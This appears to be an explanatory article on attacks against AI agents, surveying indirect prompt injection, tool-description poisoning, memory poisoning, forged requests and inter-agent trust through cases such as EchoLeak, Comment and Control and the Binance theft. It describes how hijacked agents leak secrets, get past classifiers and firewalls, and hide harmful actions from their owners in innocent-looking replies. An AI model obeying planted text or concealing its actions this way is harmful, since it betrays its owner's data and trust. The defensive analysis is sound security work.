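# Attacks on the actions of AI agents, and the limits of restricting agent access

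## What is an AI agent, and why are its actions a target?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on someone's behalf. The tools are ordinary software, such as an email account, a web browser, a command line or a payment service. A chatbot only returns text and leaves any action to the reader. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help draft the answer, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out a reply and send it. The term has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March. Coding assistants, browsing agents and teams of cooperating agents differ greatly in design, but they all decide what to do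 and then do it.

An agent's ability to act makes it a target for outsiders. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent, by sending an email or publishing a web page, has some chance of changing what the agent does with its owner's accounts and money. Developers can try to make the model harder to fool. They and their customers can also limit what the agent can access, so that a fooled model does less harm.

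Agents with this kind of reach became consumer products in the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that subscribers paying $20 a month had gained access to OpenAI's Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through whichever accounts a user connects. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, reported that Meta's Muse can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information.

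### The agent loop

An email assistant makes a convenient example, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a hypothetical one called Email-Bot. It reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. Suppose its owner types a request to answer the colleague who asked when the budget meeting is. The assistant then works through a loop:

1. A program around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text and images the model has before it when it chooses its next step. At the start this holds the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the owner's request.
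2. The model processes the context and produces output. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something. This one asks for the unread mail.
3. The surrounding program executes the call. The model never touches the mailbox itself; it emits text, and other software turns that text into an action.
4. The program adds the result, in this case the unread messages, to the context.
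5. The model runs again on the longer context and chooses again. It might search the inbox for the meeting date, receive the search results, and then call the tool that sends a reply.
6. When the model produces output with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the owner gets a closing message.

Commercial coding agents work the same way. InfoQ (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the program appends each tool call to the original prompt and queries the model again until the model signals that it has finished. Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests, gets three failures, and then opens the relevant files. Nobody scripted that order in advance. Agents can handle tasks that their developers never spelled out because they choose each step based on earlier results.

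The same dependence creates the security problem. A stranger's email enters the context at step 4, alongside the owner's request, and the agent takes it into account in every later choice. Long tasks give attackers more openings. OpenAI says a single Codex turn may contain hundreds of tool calls, and any of them may bring in new material from outside. A person doesn't have to start each task, so an agent can read outside material while its owner is doing something else. For example, OpenAI suggests in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot could find that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

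### Access, and who grants it

An agent's access consists of the data it can read, the tools it can call, the credentials it holds and the destinations it can reach. The email assistant can read the whole inbox and has tools for fetching, searching and sending. It holds a login for the mail account and can write to any address.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these matters as scales along which designers can place an agent. An agent may have access to no sensitive data, a predefined set or an arbitrary range. It may only produce text, or also retrieve information, or also change things by editing files, running commands or sending messages. It may take in no outside data, data from predefined sources, or data from any source. Designers can in principle move an agent along one scale without changing the others, though Kim and colleagues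 caution that real implementations often tie them together. The email assistant, one of the first things people want an agent for, is unusually exposed because it sits at or near the far end of all three scales. Strangers can write to it, an inbox may contain almost anything, and it sends mail.

Several parties decide how much access an agent gets. The developer chooses which tools exist, and the user connects accounts and sets permissions. Meta lets Muse's users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it for them, and Muse checks with them before it sends an email or buys something (Meta, 2026). The companies that run the connected services can also limit access, as can the user's employer. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT checks each action against the connected app's capabilities, the provider's permissions and the policies of the user's workspace, and may deny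 a request instead of asking the user to approve it.

In practice, people give agents more access than the task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives as examples an email assistant with write access to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asked. The agencies want strict adherence to least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. People are tempted to grant more because each extra permission saves an interruption, and they adopt agents to be interrupted less.

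### A bad action on the owner's authority

Suppose one of the unread messages comes from a stranger, who has worded it so that the model treats part of it as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. A chatbot that summarises mail would then produce a false or misleading summary, which can do harm, but only after a person reads it and acts on it. Anthropic draws a contrast between a manipulated chatbot, which gives a bad answer, and a manipulated agent, which takes a bad action in the world.

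Meta outlines an attack on Email-Bot in which a spam message makes the agent collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker with its own email tool. The agent could also send phishing messages to the owner's friends, who would have good reason to trust them. An agent has been hijacked when it takes an action that the attacker chose and the user did not want.

The attacker in this story never learned a password or broke into a mail server. He had no right to read the inbox, but the assistant did, and he could write to the assistant. Computer security has long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it for a person who lacks that authority. The request to send passes the mail server's check because it comes from an account with permission to send. A conventional permission check establishes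 which account is acting, but not who wanted the action.

Acting under an agent's identity also helps an attacker avoid detection. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's name, so they look normal and the organisation discovers the attack late.

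It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. Anthropic told NIST that the threats it listed came from its own research and from staged attacks, and that most criminals still earned more from phishing and ransomware. It expected that to change as companies let agents handle more sensitive data and take more consequential actions. Kim and colleagues are less reassuring, and list recent incidents in which attackers used prompt injection to get into private code repositories on GitHub and attacked web agents to reach people's bank accounts. The two accounts agree that an agent becomes a more attractive target as it gains access to more data and systems.

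### Three positions for an attacker

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have to an agent at the moment of the attack.

An attacker who controls outside content cannot talk to the agent directly, but can plant material where the agent will find it. Anyone who knows the owner's address can do this to the email assistant by sending a message. Kim and colleagues call this position the most constrained of the three but highly realistic. The planted material doesn't need to contain instructions. A false account number in an otherwise normal invoice can be enough if the agent pays it. Kim and colleagues also count third-party tools as outside content, since an attacker can write instructions into a tool's name or description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool.

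An attacker who controls some of the user's input can influence the agent more directly. He may be one of several people allowed to send requests to a shared agent, or he may get his own text into an otherwise innocent request. For example, the owner of the email assistant might paste in a prompt from a website without reading all of it.

The strongest position for an attacker, and the hardest to obtain, is control of a component inside the system. That component may be the model itself, if the attacker has built in a hidden behaviour that a later input triggers. It may also be the agent's memory, which some agents use to keep notes and records of past actions from one session to the next.

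These positions describe where an attack starts, but an attack can move from one to another. Many agents update their own memory during normal work by saving preferences or summaries of documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can put misleading content in a document and let the agent save it. The attacker has then changed the inside of the system while controlling only outside content. The agent may act on the saved note weeks later, long after any scan of incoming material.

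### Misuse and mistakes

Agents also do harm when no outsider has interfered. If the owner of the email assistant tells it to send fraudulent messages, that is misuse, because the owner wants the messages sent, the agent acts on the owner's authority, and nobody has deceived it about either. Misuse is easy to tell from an attack with a personal assistant, but harder inside an organisation, where the person giving the instructions is often not the one whose authority the agent carries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The agent is a confused deputy, because the employee used its access to delete logs he could not have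 deleted himself, although the case could also be called misuse because he is a user.

Mistakes involve no ill will from anyone. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a certain sender. The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only the past month's emails from that sender. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, which is part of the difficulty. In another example, an agent without email access finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In both cases, nothing has malfunctioned and the agent has stayed within its permissions. Anthropic complained to NIST that the institute's frameworks cover outside attackers and deliberate misuse but have no category for mistakes like these.

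The distinction affects the choice of defence. A filter that looks for malicious text in incoming mail does not help when the owner's own request is ambiguous. A limit on access works regardless of the cause, because an assistant that cannot delete mail will not delete it for an attacker, for a dishonest user or through a misunderstanding.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Researchers who test agents against attacks mostly report two quantities. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent take the harmful action:

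attack success rate = attempts that end in the harmful action ÷ all attempts

If testers send the email assistant 200 hostile messages and it forwards private mail in 10 cases, the attack success rate is 5%. That rate applies only to those messages and that harmful action, and more skilful messages could produce a higher one. It is also a rate per attempt, while a real attacker may try as often as they like. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

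Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes:

utility = legitimate tasks completed ÷ all legitimate tasks

Testers can measure the share of tasks an agent completes with or without an attack under way, and the difference can be informative. An assistant that abandons its work whenever it meets a suspicious message may have an attack success rate of zero, but anyone can stop it from working by sending such a message. The attack success rate and the task completion rate therefore mean little separately. An email assistant with no tool for sending mail will never forward the inbox to a stranger, but it will also fail every task that requires a reply.

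## How can text that an agent reads change what it does?

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts text where an agent will find it. The agent reads the text during ordinary work, the model treats part of it as an instruction, and the agent makes a tool call as a result.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the problem with an example from recruitment. A company uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve him for interview. A recruiter who opened the CV would not see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may act on it. If the system could also send invitations, the candidate might have an interview before anyone had looked at his application.

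Attackers can plant text in many other places. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack agents in simulated workplaces. The organisers let participants put text only where a real outsider plausibly could, such as in a product review, a comment in a code file or an advert beside a web page.

Breaking the chain at any point would stop the attack, but the first two events are hard to prevent without giving up use of the agent. People have email addresses so that others can write to them, and a coding agent has to read bug reports from people its owner has never met. The remaining places for a defence are the model's handling of the text and the resulting tool call.

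### Why the model has no reliable marker

A language model works on tokens, the short pieces of text into which software splits its input. The developer's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It produces tool calls in the same way, as runs of tokens. David C writes that the model does not distinguish between "data" and "instructions" and only ever predicts the next token.

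Developers can label outside content to help the model distinguish it from instructions. They can also train the model to give the developer's and the owner's instructions priority over anything else that looks like an instruction. Both measures make attacks harder. But the label is just more text in the same sequence, and training produces a strong tendency to follow the right instructions rather than the strict rule that security requires. An attacker only has to find wording that overcomes this tendency. Filters that block known hostile phrases are less effective, because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways.

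Knowing exactly where each passage came from would help an agent, but the agent would still have to judge which requests its owner would want it to carry out, because ordinary messages are full of legitimate instructions. A colleague may ask for the reply to go to a different address, or a bug report may list the commands that reproduce the fault. An owner may also say "do what Maria asks in her email", and the agent is then supposed to follow text that somebody else wrote.

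### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers often explain prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and its program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor can then type a further command, which the database runs, and may be able to copy or alter everything the shop has stored. In both attacks, a developer has joined trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the outsider's data ends up working as an instruction.

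Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with blanks and sends the values to fill them separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command, whatever the visitor typed. David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix, and current models provide no basis for one. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection attacks.

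His argument is strong for models as they now work, but it rests on their design and doesn't prove that no future design could do better. In one place he writes that the risk cannot be mitigated, and elsewhere only that there is "a good chance" it never will be in the way SQL injection was. The stronger claim has some support beyond current architecture, because a database loses nothing by treating a customer's name as inert text, but an agent can't answer an email without letting its content affect what it does.

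David C wants developers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. A model can't make that check reliably, so he tells developers to assume that it will sometimes fail and to consider the consequences. The worst case, on his account, is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore wants most of the protection to come from conventional software that limits the system's actions. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

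David C still accepts the historical part of the analogy. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a large share of websites used databases and few of those sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies building AI into most of their applications will repeat the pattern. The outcome may be worse this time, because the better defaults for SQL injection included a real cure, and prompt injection may not have one.

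### What a hijacked agent can do

The agent's tools determine what a planted instruction can achieve. Many of the flaws that researchers have found in commercial products expose private data. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text, and some way to send data out. Products from several companies have had this combination. For instance, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) reported in September 2026 on weaknesses that exposed the customer records behind Salesforce's agents.

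An attacker can change records by getting the agent to edit, approve or cancel something in a system it already uses, without needing a way to get data out. The competition's simulated workplaces included booking systems, approval queues and content moderation dashboards, where one wrong click can cause harm.

Money is at risk when an agent can buy things or approve payments. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions a purchasing agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders after attackers altered its memory to raise its spending limit. The article doesn't name the company, so the case deserves some caution. An attacker can also cost the owner money without receiving any of it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists running up an agent's computing bills as a separate attacker goal.

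Attackers often get an agent to run code as a step towards another goal. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular software projects and set one up. The assistant reads the project's introductory file, where an attacker has planted an instruction to download and run a program. If the assistant complies, the program can do whatever the assistant's account can do on that machine, including reading files and using stored passwords. The agent's other tools then matter much less, because the attacker can act through the program instead.

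Small sabotage that resembles the task is the hardest outcome to notice. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. An agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and its owner misses the deadline. Another agent, asked to fix a bug, adds a backdoor that gives the attacker hidden access to the program. Both agents use only tools that the legitimate task also requires, so somebody looking over a list of their actions would see ordinary email handling and code editing.

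### Concealment

An attack is concealed when the agent's final reply, which is all most people read, shows no sign of the harmful action. In the deadline example, the user asks whether anything in the inbox is urgent. Text planted in what looks like a marketing email makes the agent mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary of the other messages and has no reason to look further. A hijacked agent may also give a plausible but false explanation of what it did.

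Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks could make an agent take a harmful action and conceal it in its visible reply. In most of their 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked the tool calls to see whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on several criteria, always including concealment. Every score had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the check on tool calls, so a few of the recorded successes may not have been concealed. The 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, including some against each of the 13 models.

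The competition's conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real outsider would have to find out or guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. The competition did show that a model can take a harmful action and leave it out of its report, and that many people can find text that makes it do this.

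Most agent products keep a log of tool calls that a user could check, but both the logs and the model's written reasoning are long and complicated, and providers usually don't show the reasoning in raw form. Inspecting every step would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Attackers can also hide the planted text, as the job candidate did with his CV. They can do this even when the results of the attack are visible, and an attack that starts from visible text can still end with an innocent-looking reply.

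### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's material and adding relevant items to the model's context. It can read work emails, chats and files, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

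The attacker only had to supply the email. Once Copilot had brought it into the context, the planted instructions could expose any other material there to the attacker, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. Earlier attacks of this type mostly relied on a person clicking a link into which the assistant had put private data. EchoLeak needed no click, so researchers call it a zero-click attack. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, describes how the attack also evaded several defences, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection and a safeguard that removed suspicious links.

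Microsoft finished patching the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, customers didn't need to do anything because Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

The repair closed one route, but researchers kept finding others. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported an attack that needed one click. Another Copilot leak followed in August. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks. The team that had found EchoLeak, which was by then part of Cato Networks, found these too.

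All three ReLeak attacks began with an unread email that Copilot picked up when its user asked an ordinary work question. The data got out in three different ways, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, links to abilities Copilot had gained to display images, create files and run code. Microsoft had tried to block network access from the code-running feature, but Cato's researchers got around the block. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from alarm about their safety, but Microsoft accepted its findings and patched all three flaws between September 17 and November 15. Cato knew of no customers who had been harmed.

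### Comment and Control

The second case concerns coding agents on GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. Outsiders can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. Many projects run automatic jobs when someone does either, and some of those jobs now start an AI agent. In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that an attacker could hijack three such agents through text in pull requests and issues. Guan called the method Comment and Control.

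All three agents could run commands on a machine that also held secrets. These included API keys, which let a program use a paid service, and tokens that give access to a GitHub project. The details below come from The Next Web and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | What it read | What could leak | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
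| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key, GitHub tokens and other secrets on the machine | Blocked one command-line tool and revised the security advice in its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title and comments of an issue | The agent's own API key | Added protective wording to the model's standing instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Text in an issue that human readers could not see | Secrets stored where the agent was running | Described the problem as a known limitation of the architecture |

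The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents could start without any action by the project's owners. The attack on Copilot worked only after a developer assigned the issue to the agent, but the developer had no reason to be suspicious because the text was hidden. A single leaked token can lead to further harm, because whoever holds it can use it directly, without the agent.

The agents could also leak secrets through GitHub itself. Anthropic's agent, for instance, was designed to post its findings as a comment on the pull request, so an attacker could make it publish a key there for anyone to read. GitHub had placed a network firewall around Copilot, but the attack got past it.

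Guan thinks the fixes don't address the underlying cause. Google's added wording is just more input to the model, and the Gemini agent kept the same tools. Anthropic removed one tool instead of limiting the agent to those a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different wording. This is plausible, but he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

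The documentation for Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on an outsider's work. This is sound advice, but it makes the tool less useful, since changes from outsiders most need a security review.

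The companies did less about the reports than is usual for a security flaw. Anthropic rated the problem critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. GitHub at first said it could not reproduce his finding, and later paid $500. The Next Web reported that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, the catalogue number that security software uses to identify a known flaw. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. But projects on GitHub can stay on an old version of an agent for years, and without an advisory their owners may never learn that they should update it.

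Guan and the Copilot researchers were demonstrating flaws, which they reported to the vendors. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

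## How are an agent's tools, memory and identity attacked?

Some attacks tamper with an agent's own parts, or imitate the people and programs whose requests it accepts, rather than planting text in an email or web page. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) gathered 284 published attacks on agents and classed only a fifth of them as prompt injection. Most of the others go through an agent's tools, its memory or the other agents it works with.

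### Misleading tool descriptions

Many agents get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and supplies their descriptions. These descriptions are in the model's context from the start of a task, so anyone who writes one can get text to the model before the agent opens any email.

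An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. This takes more than knowing the owner's email address, because somebody has to connect the tool to the agent first. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding agent. Its researchers gave Cursor a tool for adding two numbers, with a description that also contained instructions the user did not see. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read private login keys from the user's machine and passed them to the tool along with the numbers. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but the confirmation box did not show the keys.

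In a second experiment, the malicious adding tool worked without Cursor ever calling it. The tool's description contained false instructions for using a trusted email tool that Cursor also had. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Someone checking which tools the agent had used would have found only the trusted one. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) concludes that checks on tool calls can come too late, because a tool's description can influence the model before the agent calls any tool.

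### Tools that turn harmful after approval

A supplier can change a tool's description even after a user has read it in full and connected the tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to two MCP servers. One was a trusted connector that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. The second time this server started, it supplied a new description with hidden instructions about WhatsApp, and the software did not ask for approval again. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent the chat history in its context to the attacker's number.

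The agent could already read WhatsApp messages on the user's behalf, so the attacker did not have to break the app's encryption. The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed only an unfamiliar number and the start of the text, so few people would have noticed anything wrong.

Invariant also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a hostile WhatsApp message. This ordinary indirect prompt injection leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt their wording and found the attack slightly harder this way. They suggest this may be because models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, a tool's supplier would be more dangerous than a stranger who can only send messages. The evidence is limited because Invariant reported only a few demonstrations, from April 2025, and no success rates.

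Invariant recommends pinning, in which the agent's software stores a fingerprint of the approved version of a tool and rejects any version that differs. Pinning would have stopped the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It offers less protection when a tool runs on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can change what the tool returns without changing its description.

Skills have a similar weakness. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Many come from third parties. An agent should treat a stranger's email as data rather than instructions, but an owner who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it, so a reviewer has to judge whether ordinary-looking guidance would cause harm when combined with the agent's access. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an attacker can also spread the harmful part across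 extra files, other packages or a remote service, where scanners may miss it. A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can sign a harmful skill.

### Why a compromised tool is a double risk

An attacker who takes over a tool can use either its code or the text it gives the model. The code can do whatever the account that runs it can do. The text, which includes the tool's descriptions and results, can influence the model, which controls all of the agent's other tools.

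Attackers can exploit flaws in an agent's software without fooling its model. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists one in a WhatsApp connector for Claude (*CVE-2026-46555*). Before version 0.2.1, the connector didn't check where requests came from, so any program running under the same user account could send WhatsApp messages as the user and read the user's private files. Dehghantanha cites research that found 19 flaws in 11 frameworks for building agents, all of which could let an attacker run code.

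Developers can contain bad code by running a tool in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little or no access to the rest of the machine. But a sandboxed tool still has to return text to be useful. The attack using Invariant's fact-of-the-day tool would have worked just as well from inside a perfect sandbox, because the tool needed no access to WhatsApp or the user's files. The agent did the sending through the trusted WhatsApp connector. Inspecting tool descriptions would not have revealed the flaw in that connector's code. To protect against a compromised tool, an owner has to restrict both the tool's code and what the agent can do after reading the tool's text.

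### False entries in memory

An attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's saved notes through a document the agent reads. Some agents also search a collection of documents when they get a question, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the collection includes a public wiki, for example, the attacker may be able to write to it directly. Dehghantanha notes that a few planted documents can steer an agent's answers.

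Suppose a stranger emails the email assistant that the accounts department has a new address for invoices. The assistant saves this in its notes as a useful fact. Three weeks later, its owner asks it to forward an invoice to accounts, and the assistant sends it to the address the stranger supplied.

The attack took place on the first day, but the harm came three weeks later. Truong-Le and colleagues found the same delay in 31 of the 34 memory attacks they reviewed, which took effect only when the agent retrieved the planted entry. A tester who watches the agent for one session would see nothing wrong. By the day of the harm, the context contains an honest request from the owner and a note from the agent's own memory, so a filter has no hostile message to catch. An investigator can trace the note back to the stranger's email only if the system recorded where each entry came from. The agent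 may also have gained access in the meantime that makes the attack more harmful, since a false note about payments does little until the owner connects a bank account.

According to Dehghantanha, text planted in an email usually affects one session, while a poisoned memory lasts until somebody removes it. Research on removal is sparse. Of the 452 proposed safeguards for agents that Truong-Le and colleagues counted, 14 repair a compromised system and two help with recovery after an incident. Detection is also weak in the one attack they describe in detail, AgentPoison, which targets the collections that agents search. The AgentPoison paper tested a filter for odd-looking text and a method that rewords the agent's searches, and Truong-Le and colleagues rate the protection from both as limited.

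Memory is also a poor place to keep a rule such as the purchasing agent's spending limit, which attackers reportedly raised. The payment system could have enforced the same limit regardless of what the agent's memory contained.

### Forged requests

A forged request comes from an attacker but appears to come from the agent's owner. To send one, the attacker needs access to the channel that carries the owner's instructions. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security published an example involving Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is logged in.

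In the spring, LayerX, another security firm, found an earlier version of this problem. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts placed there by a different extension, because it trusted the site without checking which program sent the command. In May, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, Anthropic restricted such commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold then found that another extension could still start these tasks by faking a mouse click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked.

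Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report from LayerX. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on July 7 and found that the flaw was still there. As of July 14, it knew of no fix or public response from Anthropic. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited the requests a program could make without restricting which programs could make them.

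The restriction still helped, because it stopped attackers from writing their own instructions. In the default mode, the user also has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking". According to The Hacker News, the extension must be able to run scripts on claude.ai, so *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far when it says that any extension a user installs could hijack Claude in this way. The Hacker News describes a demonstration of the fake click, but not one in which an attacker obtained anyone's mail.

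Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but the term fits poorly because the attacker supplied no text to the model. Anthropic had written the instructions for all nine tasks, and Claude would have been right to follow them if the user had clicked. The attack worked with every Claude model that The Hacker News lists. Making the model more resistant to hostile text would not help here, but a conventional check on the source of the click would.

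### Stolen credentials and the Binance theft

An attacker may steal a password or access token from an agent, as with the coding agents on GitHub, or use a stolen one to reach an agent. According to Dehghantanha, attacks on connected services usually require overly broad tokens, because one such token can open several systems. The harm can continue as long as the token works.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 combined stolen credentials with an AI tool. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) sets out the sequence from Binance's own report:

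- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September, a second engineer went through interviews for a job that did not exist and downloaded malicious code.
- On October 20, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines.
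- On October 29, they used one developer's machine and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. They moved the first batch of cryptocurrency out of five wallets in four minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. On the day Binance published its report, its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking much easier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the theft, but the sentence it quotes is about hacking in general. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal says the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's AI tool. He says the other methods were familiar, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly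 broad permission to deploy software, and that "none of it required a model". Segal runs a company that makes software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in emphasizing fake interviews, but his description fits the published sequence of events.

In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) reports that the first employee wanted an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advert and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. AI was the reason for the download but not the means of attack. This supports a weaker claim than his headline, which blames employees who were "vibe coding", or writing software by instructing an AI model.

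Segal is probably right that the hackers could have managed the other steps without AI, but they may still have used it, for example to invent a convincing employer. The role of Binance's internal tool is also unclear. The hackers may have fooled the model with planted text, sent it requests from an engineer's computer as if they were the engineer, or exploited the tool as ordinary software. Neither The Korea Times nor Segal says which. The case is good evidence that a company's AI tools can become part of a major theft, but it doesn't establish that the hackers hijacked this one by misleading its model.

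### Misplaced trust between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One may read incoming mail, another keep the calendar and a third pay bills. Each takes the others' messages as input, and an agent that might reject a request in a stranger's email may accept the same request from another agent.

If an agent that reads mail summarises a hostile message and passes the summary to an agent that pays bills, the attacker's request reaches the paying agent from a trusted source, in that source's own words, and may no longer look like an attack. The paying agent's developer may have considered it safe because it has no contact with outsiders. The attacker needs to control only one agent, or something it reads, to use the access of whichever agent finally acts. Restricting the mail agent's access to money therefore achieves little if the mail agent can get another agent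 to make the payment.

An attack can also spread, because each agent that accepts a hostile message may pass it on. Truong-Le and colleagues cite work in which messages that each look harmless become harmful once an agent combines them. Checking each message separately would miss this, so they want defenders to monitor the whole exchange. Verifying which agent sent a message helps against impostors, but not when the genuine agent passes on a hostile message it has accepted.

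### Counting the attacks

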